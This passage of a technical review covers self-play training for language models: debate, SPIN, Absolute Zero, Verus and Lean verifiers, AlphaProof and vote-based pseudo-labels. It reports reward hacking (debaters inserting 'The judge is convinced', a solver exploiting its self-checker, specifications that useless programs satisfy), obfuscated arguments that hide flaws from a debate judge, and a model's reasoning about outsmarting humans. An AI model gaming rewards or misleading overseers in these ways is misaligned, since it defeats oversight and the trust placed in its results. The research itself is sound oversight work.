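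The researchers' own remedy is to add more games. A language model writes new ones inside templates whose scoring code it can't change. A second model from a different family then implements the same written rules without seeing the first version, and the researchers reject the game if the two programs ever disagree about an outcome. They added 26 games this way. Because each variant is played only a few times during training, a running average per game is an unreliable baseline. They instead blend the average reward from the variant's other plays in the current batch with a prediction based on all the games. For example, if the other four plays average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. With these changes, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points after imitation.

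Feng and colleagues instead changed the reward. GPT-4 rates how abstract the reasoning in a game is, and training multiplies the advantage by that rating, so a win based on "King beats Queen" counts for less than one based on expected values. This raised the mean over the same eight benchmarks to 43.3. It also makes the reward depend partly on an ungrounded judgment, although the system's main attraction was that the rules of the game decided everything.

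Training on games can help even without an opponent. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 mostly single-player tasks such as puzzles and arcade games. The trained model scored 63.5% on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems, which was higher than versions trained on mathematics or code. Reasoning Gym includes games and logic puzzles, however, which may have favoured the game-trained model. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used search to provide the training signal, as AlphaZero does. Learning from ranked moves and their consequences raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 24.1 to 36.6 on six mathematics benchmarks, but the benefit varied between models.

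The case for competition is even weaker outside games. *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) compared training with and without the adversarial part. In blinded comparisons, the competitive version won 28, lost 29 and tied 9. An early advantage of 29% on 18 cases had reversed by 29 cases. The samples are small, so the results are stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a modest one.

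### SPIN: the opponent is last round's model

SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning, uses the word "self-play" for something quite different. Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced it in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024). For each prompt $x$, the method takes a reference answer $y$ from a dataset and an answer $y'$ from the previous version of the model, $p_t$. The new version $p_\theta$ trains to minimize

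$$\log\left(1 + e^{-z}\right), \qquad z = \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}{p_t(y' \mid x)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in probability. The loss falls when the new version makes the reference answer more probable and its predecessor's answer less so. The new version then becomes the opponent for the next round.

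SPIN ranks the reference answer above the model's own because of where it came from, not because it won a game, so the reference wins even if the model's answer is more accurate. Training stops once the model's answers have the same distribution as the data, because nothing then distinguishes the two on average. SPIN therefore trains the model only to match its dataset, whereas AlphaZero's training has no such ceiling. A Go program trained this way would aim only to play like the professionals in its records. SPIN can still be a good way to get more out of a fixed set of examples.

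### Debate: a zero-sum game with a judge

*AI Safety via Debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to keep the contest without a rules engine. Two copies of a model give different answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One copy's win is the other's loss, so the minimax condition holds, but the judge now decides the payoff.

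The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose the question is whether a character in a long novel ever visits Paris. The debater who says he does, whether honest or lying, has to cite a page, and the judge can check that page without reading the whole novel. If the claim holds, both copies tell the truth at equilibrium, because any lie loses to a good reply.

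Irving and his co-authors support this with an analogy from complexity theory. Suppose the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With one adviser, who may be honest or dishonest, the judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, as with a sudoku. With two debaters who play optimally, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

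Alternating turns let a judge assess a claim about a whole game by looking at one line of play. For example, if a game has 10 options each turn, the claim that a player can force a win within 20 moves involves $10^{20}$ possible lines. But if one debater always chooses the best move for the claim and the other the best move against it, the judge only has to look at the final position of the line they play. This assumes that the debaters can find those moves and that the judge reads the final position correctly.

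The 2018 paper tested debate in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels, and the debaters, who saw the whole image, took turns revealing them. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9%. The debaters chose pixels by tree search, without training.

### Obfuscated arguments and the prover-estimator reply

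Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious weakness of debate in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many subclaims so that at least one is wrong but nobody can tell which. If one of 100 subclaims is false and the honest debater has to guess which one to challenge, with only one challenge allowed, she finds the error 1% of the time. Even if she is certain that there is an error somewhere, saying so doesn't help, because a judge who accepted that objection would also have to reject every correct long argument.

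In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the prover, Alice, still breaks the question into subclaims, but the second debater, an estimator called Bob, gives each subclaim a probability instead of looking for the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

In the example, Bob can give each subclaim a probability of 99%. If the errors are independent, the whole argument has a 37% chance of being correct. To win, Alice has to identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If she doesn't know where the flaw is either, she can't do this reliably, so hiding the flaw doesn't help her.

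The method needs a stability assumption, roughly that small errors in Bob's probabilities don't change the answer to the main question. A chain of 100 necessary steps is very unstable. If Bob says 98% instead of 99% for each step, his estimate for the whole argument falls from 37% to 13%, and an honest Alice with a correct proof may fail to get it accepted. A conclusion that rests on many separate pieces of evidence is more stable. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, an honest Bob can still defeat a false argument without the assumption, but some true claims may go unconfirmed. Researchers don't yet know how many questions of practical interest have stable arguments.

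### What happens when debaters train

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines two measures, and experiments need both. A debater's win rate is the share of debates it wins after arguing both sides. Judge accuracy is how often the judge picks the correct answer when two identical copies debate. Between identical copies, the win rate is one half by construction, whether the judge is right 95% of the time or 55%. Because the game's own scores don't show whether training is going well, researchers test on questions with known answers.

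Many of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages that only the debaters can read. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate between strong models raised accuracy to 76% for model judges and 88% for human judges, compared with 48% and 60% without it. Those debaters had not trained against each other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters by self-play on QuALITY, and judge accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points. Training a single model to persuade the judge, with no opponent, brought no such improvement.

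Newer work trains debaters against weaker judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used RLAIF (reinforcement learning in which a model supplies the verdicts) to compare an answer alone, an answer with a critique, and an answer with a critique and a rebuttal. When the model only had to answer, it learned to impersonate other speakers and insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced". With a weakened judge, each extra turn slowed the decline in the judge's reliability and improved accuracy on held-out questions. Three turns with the weakened judge nearly matched the accuracy of two turns with the standard one. The judge still became less reliable as training went on.

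Rebuttals may matter only under this kind of pressure. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debaters without training them, on code and logic tasks that a program could check, and found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Most of the benefit came from a single critique, which helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In two pairings of models that didn't meet these conditions, debate had no effect, and the judge checked claims much less often once a critic had spoken.

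Whether a judge checks claims also seems to depend on whether the judge is a human or a model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the contrast in its title, which is encouraging for debate as Irving and his co-authors first described it, with a human judge. But self-play needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so the judge during training is nearly always a model.

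## Answers checked by running code or checking proofs

A computer can check answers to problems in code and formal mathematics, so a model can practise on problems it writes itself without anyone's opinion deciding the reward. Debate needs a judge because most questions have no such mechanical check.

### One program, three kinds of task

*Absolute Zero*, in which one model both writes and solves coding tasks, builds each task from a program, an input, and the output that Python produces when it runs one on the other. Suppose the program adds up the positive numbers in a list, so that the input `[3, -1, 4]` gives 7. The model can practise on this in three ways:

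- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that produces it.
- In induction, it sees several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes the program.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes the program and the input. For induction, the system draws a program from its store of earlier tasks, and the proposer writes new inputs and the description. The solver sees half of the resulting input-output pairs and must write a program that also reproduces the hidden half, so memorizing the pairs in the prompt doesn't help.

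Python runs every proposed program before the task enters the store. The system rejects the task if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses packages that could damage the machine, or gives a different output on a second run.

Training starts from one hand-written example, a function that returns its input unchanged. The pretrained model uses it to write the first set of tasks, though the researchers think it could have done so without the example. "Zero data" describes only this stage of training, since pretraining included a great deal of human code.

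The same model then proposes and solves all three kinds of task in every training step. Typical rewards differ across the six combinations of role (proposer or solver) and task type, so the method subtracts a separate average for each, much as SPIRAL does for the two players in a game. The proposer gets a higher reward for harder tasks, but none for tasks that the solver always or never gets right. Its prompt also includes some earlier tasks and an instruction to propose something different.

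### What running a program certifies

In deduction, the executor certifies only that the program gave this output for this input when it ran. Two runs are a fairly weak test of whether the output is stable. On its own, the test would have a 1 in 2 chance of admitting a program that returns the result of a coin flip. The solver would then match the recorded output in about half of its attempts, so the task would look like a sensible one of medium difficulty. Five runs would cut the chance of admission to 1 in 16, but the researchers settled for two to save computing time.

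In abduction, the executor checks whether an input produces the given output, and any input that does is correct. In the example above, a solver can therefore answer `[7]`, which gives 7, without noticing that the program ignores negative numbers.

Induction has the weakest check because Python tests the program on only some inputs. If no list in the task has more than three numbers, a program that uses only the first three will pass. The proposer chooses those inputs, so the strength of the test depends on the model. *Learning to Solve and Verify* goes further and has one model write both the code and the tests. Running them shows only whether the two agree. If the model treats the lower of the middle two numbers as the median of four, its code and tests can agree on the wrong answer.

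None of these checks establishes whether a task is worth learning. Ten thousand variations on reversing a string would all pass.

### Comparison with curated tasks

The researchers tested their models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, then averaged the coding and mathematics scores. The table compares these models with two that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on curated tasks: CodeR1, trained on programming problems, and Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained on mathematics.

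| Model | Starting model | Curated tasks | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| *Absolute Zero* | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| CodeR1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |

The best self-play model beat the best earlier one by 1.8 points. Much of this lead seems to come from the starting model. Self-play starting from plain Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.8 points below Open-Reasoner-Zero and level with Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the model, which scored 46.7. Two of the mathematics benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one problem changes either score by 3.3 points. Self-made tasks therefore seem to have worked about as well as curated ones, which is a strong result for a method that needs no problem set.

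The gain in mathematics is more surprising, because the model practised only on Python. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points when training started from the coder model and by 10.9 when it started from the plain one. In the paper's comparison, models trained on curated code gained an average of 0.65 points, but most of them started from an instruction-tuned model that was already good at mathematics. The two that started from the coder model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, so self-play still has a large advantage when the starting model is the same.

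Larger models gained more. The model with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points overall, the one with 7 billion gained 10.2, and the one with 14 billion gained 13.2. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from Meta, gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on curated mathematics problems.

The researchers also tested the method with parts removed, using plain Qwen2.5-7B. Training on deduction alone lowered the average score from 46.8 to 43.3. Leaving earlier tasks out of the proposer's prompt lowered it to 43.8. When they prompted the proposer but trained only the solver, the score was 45.4, so training the proposer added only 1.4 points. Most of the benefit came from solving varied tasks with reliable answers.

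During the Llama run, the researchers found a disturbing passage of reasoning in which the model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment", mentioned several similar cases from the same model, and recommended human oversight of such training. A strange sentence in a model's reasoning is weak evidence about what the model would do, but it does show a limit of the reward. The executor checks only the final answer, so when that answer is correct, the update also reinforces whatever reasoning came before it.

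### Does the solver learn anything new?

A higher score can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. Researchers distinguish the two with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 60% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 has risen from 6% to 30%. But with 200 attempts per problem, the base model would almost always solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

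In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) ran this test on the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter coder versions of Absolute Zero. The trained models did better than the base models at small $k$ and worse at large $k$, although the difference at large $k$ wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that self-play mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

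They also argue on theoretical grounds that training can't produce solutions outside the base model's support, meaning the set of answers to which it gives some probability. Taken literally, this excludes very little, because a language model normally gives every string of tokens at least a tiny probability. The practical version is more persuasive, which is that a solver can't learn from a correct answer it never samples. But practice on an easier task from the proposer might make such an answer likely enough to sample.

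The proposer made the tasks harder over time. Chae and colleagues took 800 deduction tasks from different stages of training and had the models answer each one eight times. The models solved later tasks less often and wrote longer responses to them.

At the same time, the model's answers became less varied. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell during training. It fell more slowly when the researchers left the proposer untrained, probably because the shared weights then received updates from only one role. They also tried rewarding the proposer most for tasks with a 50% success rate, as R-Zero does, and final validation accuracy dropped by 2%.

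### From tests to proofs

Formal verification can rule out mistakes on all the inputs a program is meant to handle, while running the program on a few inputs can miss mistakes on others. Someone writes a specification, with preconditions that limit the inputs and postconditions that describe the required output. The solver then writes a program, along with any intermediate facts the proof needs, and a verifier tries to prove that every permitted input leads to an acceptable output.

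Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, built a self-play loop around Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Verus is sound, meaning that any program it accepts meets its specification. Its false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) is therefore zero relative to the specification, barring bugs in Verus. But it isn't complete, and sometimes rejects a correct program because it can't find a proof. For this reason, the researchers train only on accepted programs and don't penalize rejected ones, whereas GRPO would.

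Each round of their loop works as follows:

1. The solver writes 10 programs for every specification in the pool, and Verus checks them.
2. The original model trains on the accepted programs, with at most one per specification, and becomes the new solver.
3. The success rates determine whether each specification counts as easy, medium, hard or impossible.
4. The proposer sees 12 labelled examples and writes new specifications at a requested difficulty. It learns only from these examples, and its weights don't change.
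5. Verus discards specifications that aren't well formed, which is about half of them, and the rest join the pool.

The starting pool came from Dafny2Verus, a set of 274 specifications that an earlier project had translated from another verification language. In the transfer learning setting, the researchers trained the model from this pool and tested it on other benchmarks. In the test-time training setting, the pool started with the test specifications, without solutions, so the model could practise on the problems it would be tested on.

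With test-time training, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 65.6% of Dafny2Verus on the first attempt, compared with 34.5% when it trained only on its accepted solutions to the starting specifications. In transfer to MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, it scored 25.3% and 11.0%, respectively. Spreading the training over more rounds also helped. With a total of 1,000 new specifications, the model scored 21.0% on Dafny2Verus when it trained on them all at once and 42.3% when it trained over five rounds.

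A proof leaves one large gap, which is the specification itself. Wilf and colleagues illustrate verification with a sorting function whose postcondition asks only for a sorted result. The following program, constructed for this example, satisfies such a condition:

```rust
fn sort(v: Vec<i32>) -> (result: Vec<i32>)
    ensures
        forall|i: int, j: int|
            0 <= i < j < result.len() ==> result[i] <= result[j],
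{
    Vec::new()
}
```

The `ensures` clause requires each number in the result to be no larger than any number after it. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list, which has no numbers to be out of order, so the proof is valid even though the program is useless. A better specification would also require the result to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A human programmer would probably notice the omission, but in self-play the proposer writes the specification, and the solver earns its reward for any program that meets it.

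### When the verifier is sound and training still fails

Wilf and colleagues removed three parts of their loop in turn.

| Removed | First-attempt success on Dafny2Verus |
|---|---|
| nothing | 65.6% |
| difficulty labels in the proposer's prompt | 60.2% |
| fresh examples in the proposer's prompt | 55.0% |
| checking of solutions before training | 31.8% |

Without the checking, the model did slightly worse than one trained only on verified solutions to the starting specifications, so the thousands of extra problems helped only when Verus filtered the answers. Performance halved but didn't collapse, perhaps because each round restarted from the original model instead of building on damaged weights.

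The labels helped only a little, partly because the proposer couldn't control difficulty well. The solver succeeded in 55% of attempts at tasks meant to be easy and 36% at tasks meant to be hard, with a wide spread in both groups. Fresh examples mattered more because they kept the tasks varied. Only 29.3% of the proposed specifications were unique with a fixed prompt, compared with 45.3% when the examples changed.

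*ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) used the same 3-billion-parameter model and the same verifier, but also trained the proposer, with one set of weights for both roles. This failed at first because the untrained model solved only 0.4% of Dafny2Verus, which left almost no successes to reinforce. Yang therefore added a warm-up in which the model first imitated 68 examples with reasoning written by two larger models, then trained on its own verified outputs from early self-play runs. The warm-up raised the score to 26.6%, and full self-play then raised it to 81.5% in the test-time-training setting.

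In each step of full self-play, the proposer writes eight variations on each of eight specifications from the pool, and the solver writes eight solutions to every variation that passes a filter. The proposer earns a reward only if exactly one of the eight solutions verifies. The solver's advantages are divided by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation, so when only one solution passes, it gets an advantage of +7 and each of the others gets −1. A new specification joins the pool only if it is novel and at least one solution has passed. The filter also rejects vacuous postconditions, which every output satisfies. The sorting condition above isn't vacuous in this sense, since it rules out an unsorted list.

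Yang then turned off the updates for one role at a time:

- Without proposer updates, the model kept pace for the first 100 steps and levelled off by step 300. At step 499 it was 14.4 points behind the full method.
- Without solver updates, the proposed tasks became either trivial or unsolvable, and by step 400 the score was below its starting point of 26.6%.
- A run that proposed tasks only from the original specifications reached 51.3% at step 400, then fell to 12% by step 1,999. It also used a different proposer reward and a different rule for choosing specifications, so Yang doesn't attribute the collapse to any one of these.

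Verus was equally sound in all of these runs. It prevented the solver from earning rewards for programs that failed their specifications, but it couldn't ensure that the tasks stayed useful. Each result comes from a single run, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

Yang also tried giving partial credit for signs of a well-formed answer, such as including the required clauses. In informal trials, this repeatedly made the final results worse. If the reward can only be 0 or 1, the model isn't updated when every attempt fails. With partial credit, it is still pushed towards the failed answers that look most well-formed.

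Yang's model scored 81.5%, well above the 65.6% that Wilf and colleagues reported, but part of the gap comes from the prompt. With Wilf and colleagues' prompt format, which includes a worked example, Yang's model scored 74.3%. Wilf and colleagues' larger run, with 32,000 new specifications per round, also reached 74.3%, and it did better than Yang's model on MBPP and HumanEval, another set of programming problems. Training the proposer may save some effort, but these results don't establish that it leads to a better solver.

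Yang's results also show the pattern from the pass@k tests. Of 74 MBPP problems, the trained model solved 30 in all 100 attempts, 40 in none, and only 4 in some. Wilf and colleagues' model solved fewer problems than Yang's on a single attempt (36.8% against 44.1%) but more with ten attempts (53.7% against 45.9%).

### Lean as referee

Lean is a proof assistant, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a small program called the kernel can check. Lean provides nearly everything a rules engine for mathematics needs, because the kernel determines whether a proof is complete and correct.

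A prover that practises on a fixed set of theorems soon stops improving, because it rarely finds proofs for the ones that remain. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) have one model act as both the prover and a conjecturer, which invents new theorems, often variants of known results. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026), the conjecturer is trained to write theorems that the current prover can only just prove. The paper also mentions Minimo, an earlier system in which a conjecturer and a prover learn from scratch, using tree search to find proofs.

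AlphaProof is the closest descendant of AlphaZero. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) treat a proof as a single-player game. A position is the list of facts established so far and goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a short command that transforms the current goal in Lean. Each tactic has a reward of −1, so the value of a position is minus the number of steps left. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the value is that of the part with the longest proof.

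A 3-billion-parameter network suggests tactics and estimates the value of each position, and a tree search tries the suggestions in Lean. Using Lean addresses two of the obstacles to searching ordinary text. Lean rejects invalid steps immediately, and it shows when two differently worded tactics lead to the same position, so the search can merge them and keep its visit counts meaningful. Because there is no fixed list of moves, the search samples a few tactics at each position and more at the positions it visits most.

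AlphaProof relied more on human data than AlphaZero did. Its network was first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then trained to imitate 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's library of formal mathematics. AlphaProof also needed many different statements to prove, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board. The team used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, many of them alternative versions of the same problem. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each statement, searching more on those it had failed before.

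The system discards failed attempts and trains the network only on completed proofs and disproofs. Unlike a lost game in AlphaZero, a failed proof attempt gives no clear result, because the theorem may just need more search. The network can therefore keep overrating a dead end unless similar positions appear in successful proofs.

After training, the program solved about 30% of a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions couldn't reach this level even with far more search, which is better evidence of new ability than a rise in pass@1 would be.

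For problems that remain unsolved, AlphaProof generates its own training problems. A version of Gemini, Google's general language model, writes variants of the target problem, including special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. It builds further variants from promising ones over up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands of statements per problem. A copy of the prover trains on both these statements and the target. The table shows success rates for past IMO problems and for held-out problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. A TPU is Google's AI chip.

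| Method | Average computing per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses a thousand times as much compute as the second and scores about 15 points higher. The benefit also depended on the subject. With training on variants, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the IMO problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics.

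At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved, after training for two to three days on variants of each one. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Some problems asked for an unknown answer, such as all the functions with some property, so Gemini first suggested hundreds of candidates. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. A system that could only prove statements would have had to keep trying to prove them.

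### What a proof certifies

A Lean proof certifies that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, but the software around Lean's kernel still requires some care. To test one tactic at a time, AlphaProof's environment temporarily marks unfinished goals as solved using a private axiom. This axiom could prove anything if it appeared in a final proof, so Hubert and colleagues recheck each finished proof in standard Lean and confirm that it relies only on Lean's three usual axioms.

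The kernel can't check that the formal statement matches the problem someone had in mind. For example, subtracting $b$ from $a$ and adding it back should give $a$, but this claim becomes false if a translator declares the variables as natural numbers. Lean then defines 3 − 5 as 0, so adding 5 back gives 5 instead of 3. A translation can also make a problem trivial by including contradictory assumptions, such as a natural number being less than zero. Any conclusion then follows, and the proof takes a line or two.

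Such mistakes do little harm during training. The mistranslated claim about subtraction is still a valid Lean statement, so AlphaProof can practice by disproving it. Trivial statements waste some computing, but AlphaProof attempts a statement less often after proving it several times in a row.

Translation errors matter much more when someone wants the answer to the original problem. Lean experts judged the team's translation system correct on 60% of 50 representative IMO problems, with accuracy ranging from 81.3% in algebra to 33.3% in combinatorics. For the 2024 IMO, experts translated the problems by hand.

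## Answers checked by the model's own agreement or confidence

Lean can check a statement only after someone has written it in Lean's language, and most questions are never written that way. For questions with short answers, the substitute that takes the least compute is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often each answer comes up. GRPO already samples a group of answers to each question, so counting them adds almost no compute.

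### How a vote becomes a label

The most common answer in the group becomes the training label, called a pseudo-label. "Majority vote" is a loose name for this, since the most common answer can have far fewer than half of the votes.

This can help because a model's most common answer to a question is often more reliable than a single sampled answer. Suppose a model trains on 100 questions and 55% of its sampled answers are correct. On 70 of the questions, the most common answer is correct and makes up 70% of the samples. On the other 30, the most common answer is wrong and the correct one makes up 20%.

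If training continues until all samples agree, accuracy on the 70 questions rises from 70% to 100%, which raises the average by 21 points. Accuracy on the other 30 falls from 20% to zero, which lowers it by 6 points. Overall accuracy therefore rises from 55% to 70%. It stays there because the samples now agree on every question, including the 30 the model gets wrong, so the vote no longer provides a training signal.

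Voting without any training would also have scored 70% on these questions. Training makes a single answer as accurate as the vote, which saves computing later, but it also stops the model from giving correct answers that were in the minority. Ten samples on one of the 30 hard questions would have included a correct answer 89% of the time before training and never afterwards.

He and colleagues derive this drift towards consensus mathematically. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the commonest answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The policy that best trades off reward against this penalty gives that answer with probability

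$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the most common answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer is correct. If $\beta = 1$ and the answer starts with a probability of 40%, it rises to 64%, 83%, 93% and then 97% over four rounds. A real update moves the probability in the same direction, but only part of the way.

The proof assumes that the same answer keeps winning the vote and that every update makes some progress. To test these assumptions, the researchers trained separately on each of four competition problems, with 1,024 samples per vote. The winning answers started with 7% to 15% of the samples, never lost their lead, and had more than 98% after 50 steps. With eight samples per vote, the default in their other runs, luck can decide which answer wins first.

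The proof treats each question separately. In a real network, training on one question can change which answer wins on another, so the ceiling in the example above is approximate.

### Voting on questions the model wrote

In *R-Zero*, where the model also invents the questions, the proposer and the solver start as two copies of the same model and then train separately. Each round has four stages:

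1. The proposer trains for five steps, with the highest reward for questions on which half of the solver's answers agree.
2. The updated proposer writes 8,000 mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times.
3. The system keeps a question if between three and seven of the ten answers match the commonest one, which becomes the label.
4. The solver trains for 15 steps on the questions it kept, with a reward of 1 for matching the label.

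The label stays fixed during the fourth stage, so drift in the solver can't change it. The next round's votes, however, come from the changed solver.

The researchers point out that the filter in the third stage also acts as quality control, because answers to ambiguous questions tend to vary. But it also removes the questions on which eight or more answers agree, whose labels are most likely to be right. The solver has little left to learn from those questions, but removing them means it trains mostly on questions where the vote is less reliable.

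The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 base model.

| Parameters | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the gain came in the first 15 steps. The largest model's best score is 6.5 points above its starting score, as the paper's abstract reports, although the main results table gives a gain of 7.4. Its average on three general reasoning tests rose from 26.3 to 31.2, even though it practised only on mathematics. The researchers call the later decline a collapse, which seems too strong because every model finished well above its starting score.

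To measure the labels' accuracy, the researchers took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. They reported the accuracy of both the vote and the solver's own answers, so their results are a real version of the constructed example.

| Questions from | Solver before training on them | Its vote | Solver after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 48.0% | 79.0% | 59.0% |
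| Round 2 | 53.0% | 69.0% | 51.5% |
| Round 3 | 45.0% | 63.0% | 50.5% |

The vote was always more accurate than the solver's individual answers, but its lead shrank from 31 points to 18 as the questions got harder. The first round closed about a third of the gap between the solver and the vote. The later changes are small enough that they could be noise, since there were only 200 questions. *SPICE*, the self-play system that makes its tasks from documents, cites the fall from 79% to 63% to argue against this kind of training.

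GPT-4o also makes mistakes, so these percentages depend on the choice of answer key. When the researchers used Gemini's answers as the key on a different sample, label accuracy for a model of the same size fell from 71% in the first round to 49% in the third and 42% in the fourth. Accuracy fell steeply with both answer keys, but it's hard to say how many labels were really wrong.

The researchers doubt that bad labels are the main reason scores fell. In the third round, the smallest model lost 2.1 points even though 51% of its labels were correct, judged by Gemini's answers, while the largest gained 0.6 points with 49% correct. They suggest that training a model only on its own output may also make that output less varied and amplify the model's biases, but they did not test this directly.

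Using one network for both roles made the results worse. Label accuracy fell from 63% in the first round to 33% in the third, and the mathematics score peaked after one round. The researchers guess that a model becomes overconfident about questions it wrote itself. *Absolute Zero* also used one network for both roles and kept improving, but its answers came from Python.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

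A vote works best when a model's mistakes differ. Someone multiplying 347 by 286 can make a mistake at many points, and each mistake gives a different wrong product, while every correct attempt gives 99,242. In the rounding example from the first section, the wrong attempts all used the same school rule and outvoted the correct ones.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) tests self-play on multiplication, among other tasks. The system starts from a single prompt that names a topic. One model acts as both the proposer, which writes a question, and the solver, which answers it several times. A vote among the answers determines the solver's reward. The proposer gets a reward of 1 unless the answers are all the same or all different.

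They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model three times on each topic, using the coder version for programming. As a control, they trained models that were rewarded only for putting the answer in the right format.

| Test | Before | After self-play | After format reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 60.0% | 55.3% |
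| Programming problems | 32.0% | 39.1% | not applicable |

In multiplication, the format reward accounts for less than a quarter of the gain, so training on the vote probably made the model calculate more reliably. For linear equations, the format reward accounts for 11 of the 16 points gained, which would have looked like better algebra without this control.

The proposer's arithmetic questions also became more complicated during training. They started with sums like 563 + 247 − 189, and by step 20 included 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The second has no whole-number answer, so two samples may disagree only because they round differently, and the question can then be mistaken for a moderately difficult one.

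For programming, Chen and colleagues replace the vote with tests, because checking a program is often easier than writing one. The proposer writes five tests with each problem, and the solver's reward is the fraction its program passes. As in *Learning to Solve and Verify*, the model itself supplies the expected outputs, so the reward is only partly grounded.

This version can reward the proposer for writing bad tests. The proposer gets a reward of 1 if the solver's program passes some of the tests but not all, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the solver writes a correct program. If all five tests are correct, the program passes them all and the proposer gets 0. If one test has the wrong expected output, the program passes only the other four and the proposer gets 1. However, the higher score on programming problems suggests that this didn't ruin the training.

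In another attempt to make use of easy checking, He and colleagues trained a model on the Countdown puzzle, in which the player combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Finding the expression can be hard, but checking it takes only a few calculations. The researchers prompted the model to check its own solutions and used its verdict as the reward. Around step 200, the solver began to exploit the checker and the rewards became less accurate. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising throughout.

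The researchers class this reward as "external" because it relies on checking being easier than solving. It is still ungrounded by the definition used here, because the model could get the arithmetic wrong. The recovery is encouraging, but few tasks are as easy to check as Countdown.

### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

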